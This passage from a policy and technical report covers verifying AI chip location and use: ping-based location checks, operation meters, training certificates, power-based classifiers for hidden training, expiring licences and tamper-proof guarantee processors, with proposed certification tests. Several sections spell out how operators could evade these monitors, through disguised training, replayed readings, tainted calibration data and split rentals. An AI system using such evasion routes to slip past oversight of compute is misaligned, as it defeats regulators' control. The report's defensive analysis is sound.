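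Critics object that any function that lets outsiders query a chip gives attackers another way in. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Opponents of built-in government access often cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. Agencies were to hold copies of its keys so that they could decrypt conversations with a court's permission. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get around this arrangement.

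Unlike the Clipper Chip, a ping gives nobody a key to the user's data. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a researcher named Burga says that a ping would reveal neither what the customer is doing nor exactly where the chip is. The timing gives only a rough area, which is often precise enough to tell whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to.

This reply is right about the message, but the code that handles it is also a risk. A flaw in that code might let an attacker take control of part of the chip by sending a malformed ping. Reviewers can look for these flaws in the source code, as they do under S.A.F.E., and the designer can keep the function away from the memory that holds weights and user data. A firmware update could later add more functions, which is another reason for a certificate to name the firmware version.

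The central register is a more serious privacy problem than the ping. It would list the owner and intended location of most advanced AI chips outside China, information that would be valuable to a spy or a military planner. If a third party runs the system, its servers need as much protection as the keys in the chips, and a certifier should test the servers too.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress was debating the bill, NVIDIA began introducing its own location checks. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 and says it covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

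NVIDIA made the announcement a day before congressional hearings with Huang began. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The company is also creating a chief compliance officer post and will continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

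The requirement makes it hard to argue that location checks are impractical, but its reach is limited. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled computing power, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly three times the number of GPUs the tool covers. The new rule applies to neoclouds, so it may not cover universities, resellers or manufacturers with their own servers. Smugglers who buy through front companies will also try to keep those companies out of any category that must install the tool.

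It is also unclear how well Fleet Intelligence would withstand a dishonest customer. NVIDIA designed it to let operators monitor their chips across several data centres, and the information could show which country a chip is in. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The company did not explain in its November announcement how the tool determines a chip's location. If the location comes from a network address or an entry the customer types in, a smuggler could easily falsify it. A signed and timed reply would be much better evidence.

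### What an independent test would check

An independent laboratory could settle the question by acting as a dishonest customer. It would need a few GPUs, two sites in different countries and full control of the host computers, which is what a real smuggler would have.

| Test | What the laboratory does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Moved chip | Moves a GPU to the other site without telling NVIDIA | An alarm within a stated time |
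| Relay | Leaves a computer at the approved site to forward messages to the moved GPU | The extra delay triggers an alarm |
| Old reply | Sends a recording of an earlier valid answer | The server rejects it |
| False host | Changes the host's software, clock and network address | The reported location stays correct, or an alarm follows |
| Swapped identity | Presents a reply from one GPU as that of another | The server rejects it |
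| Silence | Disconnects the GPU | The register shows it as missing, not as still on site |
| Stolen key | Tries to extract the identity key, including by physical attack | The key stays in the chip |
| Privacy | Records and decodes everything the tool sends | No weights, user data or details of the workload |

The silence test, which checks how the scheme responds when a chip stops reporting, may be the most revealing. Honest data centres go offline for repairs, so whoever runs the scheme will be tempted to accept long gaps. A smuggler could then claim to be doing maintenance and use the time to move the chips. The scheme needs a fixed time limit, after which a missing chip counts as a failure and someone visits the site.

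The laboratory should also measure how often chips that have not been diverted fail the check, because even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm investigators. Suppose an operator checks a million chips each month, 200 have been diverted, and one in a thousand of the rest fails. The system would raise about 1,200 alarms, and only one in six would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would cut the total to about 300, of which two in three would be real.

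A good result would show that the tool works on the GPUs that report to it. To judge the tool's coverage, an auditor has to compare the register with NVIDIA's sales records and count the chips that have never reported. NVIDIA can make this comparison itself, but an outside auditor would be more credible, for the same reason CSET wants a third party to run the landmarks.

### The right place and the wrong user

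Location verification can work as intended and still miss a company in China that rents chips abroad. For example, the chips could stay in a data centre in Malaysia, respond to every ping on time and pass every inspection while the company sends them its code and data over the internet.

The US remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 requires a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100-class chips. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports efforts in Congress to give it a firm basis in legislation.

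A Chinese company could get around the threshold by renting 700 such chips from each of ten unrelated data centres. It would have 7,000 in total, although each data centre would stay below the limit. Training one large model across ten separate sites would be difficult, but running a finished model would be much easier because each request needs only a few chips.

The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary or a front company in a third country, and the exporter may have no reason to suspect it. To find out, a cloud provider has to check who owns its customers and who pays the bills. Nothing in the chip can establish this, although a function that reports how the chip is used could reveal a very large training job.

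The rule does not cover some uses of Chinese AI on American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. When a company in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and runs it on rented NVIDIA chips, the customer is not Chinese and the chips are where they should be, so a government that objected would have to regulate the model or the service.

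## Certifying chips that report or limit their own use

A regulator who wants to know whether a data centre is training a very large model needs a record of how its chips are used, which a location check doesn't provide. Engineers have proposed meters that count operations, signed certificates of what a chip ran, licences that expire, and guarantee processors that check a set of rules. Most of these exist only as designs, but the designs and some recent experiments are detailed enough to work out what a certifier would have to test.

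### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most of the work. Regulators rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them.

A chip could report its own use through a built-in meter. The meter would need a counter, protected memory for the total, and a key to sign that total. The owner would periodically send the signed total to the regulator as proof of how much arithmetic the chip had done since the last report. The total would not show whether that arithmetic trained a model, answered customers' questions, or simulated the weather.

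Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. The first is the design with thousands of tiny off-switches, which Petrie (2025) calls "security blocks" in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

| Design | Extra hardware | Strength | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | About 0.5% of an H100 for 10,000 blocks | An attacker has to defeat most of them | Blocks lie exposed across the chip, with little room for defences |
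| One guarantee processor | A separate processor and an enclosure | Engineers can concentrate the defences in one place | A single point of failure; unknown effect on speed |
| Existing performance counters | Almost none | Cheapest and quickest | Software can reach them through the firmware |

Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Most of each block is a circuit that checks signatures.

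Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. This split seems right, since a regulator can also inspect a domestic provider's bills and fine it for lying.

### Signed certificates of what a chip ran

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates for the amount of computation, the type of work, and details such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test or used a forbidden dataset. As in attestation, the chip signs its measurements with a private key, and the owner gives the matching public key to the verifier before any measurement begins. The verifier may be a regulator, a cloud company, or a rival that has agreed to the same limits.

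Current hardware can already do some of this. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on signed training records. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software on the machine at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The method depends on attestation keys of the kind that researchers have already stolen from server processors, so it is better suited to domestic regulation than to a treaty.

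Alternatively, the developer can save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a list of the data used in between. A verifier can then rerun a short stretch of training and check that it leads from one copy to the next. Ansari notes that such protocols are not yet provably secure or efficient enough for the largest training runs. They also work best with deterministic training.

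All certificates cover only the work and chips that the developer chose to report, and better cryptography can't fix this. A company could train one model with full records and another on machines it never mentions. O’Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know which chips are connected in a cluster, so that they can notice when some are missing from the report.

### Recognising training from the outside

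A rule that restricts training but allows inference (running a finished model) also requires a way to tell what kind of job a chip is doing, known as workload classification. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in data centres where nobody was trying to hide it. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against disguised training, but four studies have since done so.

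In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. It recognised only 43% to 87% of the training when the people hiding it had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise that was new to it.

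An operator who controls the machine can forge the counter readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore trust the counters only if the chip protects them from tampering, signs each reading in a way that prevents replay, and checks the monitoring software when it starts.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. For three of the four disguises tested, it caught at least 99% of training without having seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, and adding a rule that detects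 when the model updates its parameters raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be a serious drawback in a large run.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, started from the operator's declaration instead. The monitor learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm almost the whole time the GPU ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI calculations.

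This method depends on the operator recording the declared work honestly. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. Wrongly including training in the recordings is more dangerous. When about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold contained training, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to be present when the operator makes the recordings, and later run some training themselves to check that the monitor still detects it.

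A single power meter could monitor a whole data centre. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. With the best disguise found, 13% of runs escaped detection over a day, but in small-scale tests this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. Other machinery with a regular pattern of power use can also trigger false alarms. These results need confirmation in a real data centre, where the mix of jobs may be much messier than in the simulations.

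### Licences that expire

A licence turns a meter into a limit. In Petrie's design, every security block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data, and goes through the same steps:

1. When the power comes on, the block has an allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip switched off.
2. It generates a new random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner.
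3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block switches its part off again.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. The authority also doesn't have to send a signal to turn the chip off, so a thief gains nothing by keeping a stolen chip offline.

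The authority knows how much work it has licensed on each chip, but the licence doesn't control what that work is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such limits as a pause button. A national regulator or treaty body would set each operator's quota and could decline to renew it if the risks grow. Ansari describes a milder scheme from the research institute RAND, in which a GPU whose licence has expired keeps running at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells a similar service that unlocks extra processor features for a fee.

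### Guarantee processors

The most ambitious proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, much simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which would check the chip's work against a set of rules and sign a certificate if it complied. A developer could then prove to a regulator or a rival state that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The processor could also block work that broke the rules, if the owner or the authorities wanted it to.

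The operations in a large training run are difficult to count because chips pass results back and forth, so the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If B reports a running total of 3,000 and A adds its own 2,000 again, the count reaches 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. Each guarantee processor sends its whole list with the data, and the receiver keeps the highest figure it has seen for each chip. The list for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

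A developer could also stop at the limit, save the model, and load it again as if it were new data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chips accept outside data only after an auditor has vouched for it or after a delay of perhaps three months. With that delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and nine delays, or more than two years.

The enclosure has to detect a drill or a probe, for example with a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and then erase the keys or destroy the chip. Opening it for repairs would trigger the same response, so a failed part may mean replacing everything inside. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept cost increases of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support.

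### Which functions are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI, and rated each on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registers |
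| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation meters, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A domestic regulator can manage with billing records and identity checks because it has legal power over the companies that supply them. States that don't trust one another need evidence from the hardware, and most of the hardware that could provide it is still in the third row of the table.

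The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have revealed. The review also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but the studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson now provide some.

Those experiments are also the closest thing to working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution, so it too works by observing the chip. According to Ansari, nobody had built the complete flexHEG or off-switch design by April 2026, or tested either against physical attack.

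Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such functions, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. If work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments can impose these functions only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that concentration to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years, but they count only until older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips will keep working outside any hardware regime for a long time. Sensors on power cables avoid this delay.

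### How accurate a meter should be

The designers list goals such as rare false alarms but don't set pass marks, so the tests and limits proposed below are suggestions. They build on published results where possible, but no existing standard contains them.

The accuracy a meter needs depends on what the regulator wants to find out. An error of 5% is acceptable for checking whether one model crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, because going about 5% over without being noticed would hardly change what the model can do.

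Checking that a whole cluster has no hidden work is much harder. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1% under-count hides the work of 1,000. If each is as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its peak, they do this much in a year:

1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is enough to train a model above the EU threshold. Even with a 99% accurate meter, inspectors could not use the cluster's total alone to rule out such a model, so they would also need certificates for individual jobs or sensors that recognise training.

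The laboratory can check a meter by running programs whose operation count it knows. For example, multiplying two grids of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes about 2 trillion operations. The laboratory should repeat the check in every number format and on every type of circuit that can do arithmetic, and look for the program that the meter under-counts most. The limit on the meter's error has to apply to that worst case, because random errors largely cancel out across thousands of chips, but a developer who finds a type of operation that the meter misses can use that operation on every chip.

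### How many false alarms are too many

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a classifier. If 95 of every 100 jobs are inference, a program that labels every job as inference is 95% accurate but misses every training job. A standard should set separate limits for missed training and false alarms.

The limit on false alarms should depend on how many alarms inspectors can investigate. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. The evidence for this rate is weak because the GPU was in use for only half an hour of the test. The monitor raised no alarms in that half-hour, but that is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to six an hour while in use.

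To keep false alarms across 100,000 GPUs to no more than one a day, a monitor can raise at most one per 2.4 million GPU-hours. By the same statistics that apply to rare hardware errors, a laboratory would need about 7.2 million GPU-hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the monitor meets this limit. That would take 30 days with 10,000 GPUs.

Combining alarms would make the target easier to reach. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so the system could alert inspectors only when, say, 100 GPUs in a cluster raise an alarm at once. Unrelated false alarms would then rarely trigger an alert. But a software update or a newly released model changes the behaviour of the whole cluster at once, so the laboratory has to include such changes in the test.

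A reasonable first requirement is that the monitor detects at least 95% of disguised training runs. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to detect 59 out of 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The testers should know how the monitor works and use disguises that its developers have not seen, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst against such disguises. The laboratory should also count whole runs rather than short recordings. A real run gives the monitor many chances over several weeks, but a disguise that works one day will probably work the next.

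### Testing licences and guarantee processors

An off-switch can disable a working chip if it malfunctions. If each security block has a failure rate of 1 FIT (one failure per billion hours of operation), a chip with 10,000 blocks has a rate of 10,000 FIT from the blocks alone. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would then lose an average of one chip an hour. Limiting the blocks' total to 100 FIT per chip would require a rate of no more than 0.01 FIT per block.

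How a chip stops also matters. In Petrie's design, a block without a licence disables part of the chip's logic, which makes the overall computation faulty. If the chip kept running, an expired licence would cause silent data corruption. A certifier should require the chip to stop completely and report why.

| Function | Test | Proposed result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | Run programs with a known number of operations | Worst under-count of 5% for one model, 1% for a whole cluster |
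| Meter | Cut the power, reset the chip, install old firmware | The total never goes down |
| Certificate | Run a job on 16 GPUs and report only 12 | The verifier notices that four are missing |
| Certificate | Submit an old certificate, or one from another GPU | The verifier rejects it |
| Classifier | Hide 59 training runs among other work | The monitor finds all of them |
| Classifier | Run declared work for 7.2 million GPU-hours, with software updates | No false alarm reaches the inspectors |
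| Licence | Use a licence twice; let one expire during a job | The chip rejects the copy, and stops with an error message and no wrong results |
| Licence | Cut off the licensing authority for a week | The chip works until the stated expiry date |
| Guarantee processor | Offer new rules with one signature too few | The processor keeps the old rules |
| Guarantee processor | Drill into the enclosure; also ship, heat and shake it normally | It erases the keys in the first case only |

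The evaluator would need more than a finished chip to run these tests. For a meter or an off-switch, the maker has to provide the chip's layout so that the evaluator can look for paths that bypass the counting or licensing circuits. The evaluator also needs the source code, sample chips to cut open and compare with the layout, and a description of who holds the signing keys. For a classifier, the evaluator should see the raw recordings and every alarm, including those the developer considered harmless.

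### Who controls the switch

*Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority. With today's supply chain, the key holder could easily be the United States or a company subject to its laws. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this dependence, and warns that governments could use these functions for repression and established AI companies could use them to keep out competitors.

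China's dispute with NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export rules, showed how quickly trust in a chip can suffer. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Its announcement cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips but contained no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chip Security Act was still only a bill, but the proposal was enough to make the suspicion credible. NVIDIA could not easily disprove it, because much of its firmware is secret and it is hard to show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function.

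These functions also create new targets. An attacker who found a flaw in an off-switch could shut down a data centre, and one who destroyed every copy of the licensing key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. However, each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

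One answer to the mistrust is an open design. Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to read the guarantee processor's design and code. Buyers could then scan randomly chosen chips to check that they match the design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. These measures would make a secret function in the guarantee processor much harder to hide. They would not have settled the H20 dispute, because the rest of the GPU would still be closed.

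Another approach is to share control, so that a licence needs signatures from several states. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to authorise forbidden work but easier to shut the chips down. If five states share control and a licence needs four signatures, no group of three can authorise forbidden work, but any two can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only two signatures, it takes four states to stop the chips, but any two can authorise whatever they like. Joint control is safer for changes to the rules, because the old rules stay in force if the states disagree. That advantage disappears if chips must also install an update every few months to keep running, which Petrie and colleagues include as an option.

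The strongest reply is to verify compliance without enforcing it. A chip that only signs certificates gives nobody a way to turn it off, and its owner can decide whether to hand over the certificates. It is also easier to build because, according to Petrie and Aarne, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification. But a state willing to accept the consequences can still break the agreement, which an off-switch might have prevented.

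Sensors outside the chip don't require the buyer to accept any new function in the hardware. A clamp on a power cable can't change a calculation or shut down a GPU. It could still reveal secrets, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar signals to recover the structure and even the weights of models. Their probe took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of them, or about 39,000 a second. A certifier could therefore limit how fast the sensor records and test whether an expert can still extract anything about the model from its readings.

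## Keeping a certificate valid after the sale

A certificate describes the samples that a laboratory tested, as they were on the day of the test. The chips themselves may run for years afterwards, and the certificate can stop being true in four ways:

| What happens | Example | What the scheme has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware | A driver release brings new code for the security processor | Compare the versions and review the differences |
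| Changed production | The maker switches to another memory supplier | Audit the factory and test new samples |
| A newly found weakness | Researchers publish an attack that the laboratory never tried | Get the maker to report it, reassess the chip, and suspend the certificate if necessary |
| A chip altered or swapped after delivery | An owner removes a factory limit | Inspect chips where they are in use |

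### New firmware and changed production

S.A.F.E. reviews continue through a product's later firmware releases. Kondziela and colleagues recommend a gap analysis for each release. The maker gives the laboratory the differences in design, documentation and source code, and the laboratory checks whether the new features create a weakness. This takes less work than a full review, but a small change can expose an old flaw. For example, a new command might let outsiders reach code that only trusted software could reach before, so the laboratory should also check who can now reach the unchanged code.

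Under EU law, a product needs a fresh assessment after an update that counts as a "substantial modification". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, says an update counts if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance. The product is then treated as new, though the maker need not repeat tests on the parts that stayed the same. A routine security patch for a GPU would probably not count, but an update that added location checks might, because it would give outsiders a new way to contact the chip.

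EUCC, the EU's version of Common Criteria, has a similar rule. The European Commission (2025) requires re-evaluation after a "major change", meaning any change to the product or its environment that may weaken the assurance in the certificate. The scheme's rules, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, also allow a certificate to cover the maker's process for issuing patches. This would suit accelerators well, because a maker who finds a serious flaw otherwise has to either ship a repair that the certificate doesn't cover or leave customers exposed until the laboratory has finished re-evaluating the product. If the certifier has already approved the patch process, the maker can ship the repair at once. The certifier could then publish the hashes of approved firmware for customers to use in attestation checks.

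Production changes are harder to see from outside. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers to ensure that later units still meet its requirements when the design or production process changes. An auditor can check this at the factory, and certifiers already approve production sites separately from products, as TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* describes. For an accelerator, the audit would have to cover the plants that make the processor, stack the memory and assemble the package, which often belong to different companies.

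An audit can show that a maker tracks its changes, but not how those changes affect the chip. Since GPUThor's results varied widely even within one family of cards, a new memory supplier should trigger a new Rowhammer test as well as an audit.

Orrick explains that the act doesn't cover spare parts identical to the ones they replace, but that anyone who substantially modifies a product legally becomes its manufacturer. So a workshop that rebuilt GPU cards with more memory and sold them in the EU would probably have to assess them itself.

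### Reporting new weaknesses

Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any weakness in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available, so that deadline never starts for a hardware flaw that has no remedy. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but their final report is due a month after the initial assessment.

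Reports go through a single website to a national response team, which passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale. ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that makers still have to type each report into a form. The act also requires makers to tell affected users. It doesn't list certifiers as recipients of the reports, so a certification scheme should require the maker to inform its certifier at the same time.

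A weakness counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it "without permission of the system owner". Researchers who attack their own cards, as in the GPUThor study, don't trigger the reporting duty. An owner who steals the identity key from their own chip to defeat a location check apparently doesn't trigger it either, because the owner has given permission. The maker might still have to report the theft as a severe incident, but the act is unclear on this. A scheme for location checks or usage meters therefore needs its own reporting rule that covers attacks by owners and attacks that researchers have only demonstrated.

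Under EUCC, a new threat can lead to a reassessment even if the product hasn't changed. According to the European Commission, if the product passes, the certifier confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. After GPUThor, for example, a certifier could have replaced a certificate for the A6000's Rowhammer resistance with a narrower one for cards that run only trusted programs.

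Makers also have to keep testing. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance says that makers must check whether new threats require new tests, and that repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough. For example, a laboratory that only repeated the 2025 Rowhammer attack would have missed GPUThor.

### How long the maker must help

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to deal with weaknesses throughout a support period. The period must match how long customers can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. At the time of sale, the maker must state the month and year when support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

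Five years may be too short for accelerators, because cloud companies can move older chips to less demanding work and resellers can find new buyers for them. A certificate should expire no later than the maker's support ends, because after that nobody has a duty to repair the firmware. China's three-year term is more cautious, but expiry alone doesn't make anyone retest the chips already in use.

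### What withdrawal means for installed chips

A chip keeps working when its certificate is withdrawn. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, if an outside body finds that a certified product no longer complies, it must demand corrections and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If the product needs that certificate, the maker has to stop selling it. But only a national market surveillance authority or the European Commission can order the maker to recall units from customers. They can order a recall even if the product meets every requirement, provided it poses a significant security risk and endangers, for example, people's safety or an essential service.

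The act places these duties on companies that make or sell products, not on data centres that use them. A data centre could therefore keep running chips with a withdrawn certificate unless its contracts or another law forbade it. Disputes may also take time, because if one EU country objects to another's measure, the Commission has nine months from the original notice to decide whether the measure is justified.

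Recalling accelerators would be slow even if everyone agreed. If a maker could spare 10,000 replacements a month, a cluster of 100,000 chips would take ten months to replace. The certifier should therefore say what owners may still do with the chips in the meantime:

- A carmaker may have to stop using a function if a chip fault could injure someone.
- A cloud company could give each customer a whole machine if the weakness affects only shared GPUs.
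- An AI developer should move valuable weights elsewhere if the chip can no longer keep them secret.
- Treaty inspectors should stop relying on the chip's signed reports and use power sensors or site visits.

The certificate should state these limits from the start, so that buyers know what they could lose. If every serious flaw led to an immediate shutdown, certifiers would be under great pressure to call serious flaws minor.

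### Checking that delivered chips match the design

After chips leave the factory, a dealer might sell a used or weaker chip as a new one, or an owner might alter a chip to get around a limit, as Kate did with the mining card. In the data centre, inspectors can read each chip's identity key, compare it with the maker's records, and run a speed test. A tool such as Fleet Intelligence can do part of this remotely. These checks should catch most simple counterfeits, but a genuine chip with an added circuit may still have a valid key and run at normal speed.

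An operator could also load certified firmware before a visit and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, or attestation requests at random times that require a fast answer. The counter would have to be built into the hardware, so it would help only with new chips.

An inspector can quickly check a chip for alterations by comparing it with reference samples known to be good. The inspector can X-ray the package, measure the chip's power use during a fixed program, and look for differences. The reference samples should not all come from the maker, which could pick unusually good ones for the laboratory. EU authorities can buy products under a false identity for their coordinated checks, and a certifier could do the same. But comparison won't reveal a hidden circuit that is in every chip, because the reference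 samples have it too.

To look for such a circuit, a laboratory has to take chips apart. Baker and colleagues describe delayering, in which technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Chipmakers already use this method to investigate failures and patent disputes. The laboratory then has to answer three questions:

1. Do the images match the layout file, the drawing from which the factory made the chip?
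2. Does the layout match the circuit design that the maker disclosed?
3. Is that design itself free of backdoors?

If the laboratory answers only the first question, it can detect a circuit added by the factory but not one that a designer put in the layout file. To answer the second, it could rerun the software that turned the design into a layout, but that can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Answering the third question requires experts to understand the design and cannot be done from images.

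### Making the search faster

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide, so a full scan is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using several electron beams at once, or scanning only the most important parts, such as the security processor. A partial scan is much faster, but the laboratory must still check how the security processor connects to the rest of the chip, because a processor that passes the scan could be a decoy with no control over the chip.

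They also suggest taking many copies of a chip and stripping each down to a different layer, so the laboratory can photograph all the layers at the same time. This works well for a backdoor that is in every chip, but badly if only a few chips have been altered, because each copy shows only one layer. If a chip has 100 layers and the change is visible in only one, the laboratory would need 100 times as many chips as it would if it scanned each chip completely.

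### How many chips to open

Suppose a share p of the chips in a large shipment has been altered and the inspector picks n at random. The chance that none of them is altered is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. The table also covers the case where the laboratory recognises only half of the altered chips it opens, and it lists the cost of the destroyed chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

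| Share of chips altered | Samples if the laboratory recognises every altered chip | Samples if it recognises half | Cost of chips if it recognises every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | $90 million |

The number of chips inspectors need to open hardly depends on the size of the shipment, as long as the shipment is much larger than the sample. In a small shipment, fewer are enough because each chip opened noticeably reduces the number left. If 10 chips in a shipment of 1,000 are altered, inspectors still need to open about 258, roughly a quarter of the shipment, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

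Inspectors have to choose the samples themselves, and from the right group. An attacker who wants to spy on one company may alter only the chips going to that company, and a random sample of worldwide production would almost certainly miss them. Inspectors can also run cheap tests on every chip, then open those with odd results and a random sample of the rest.

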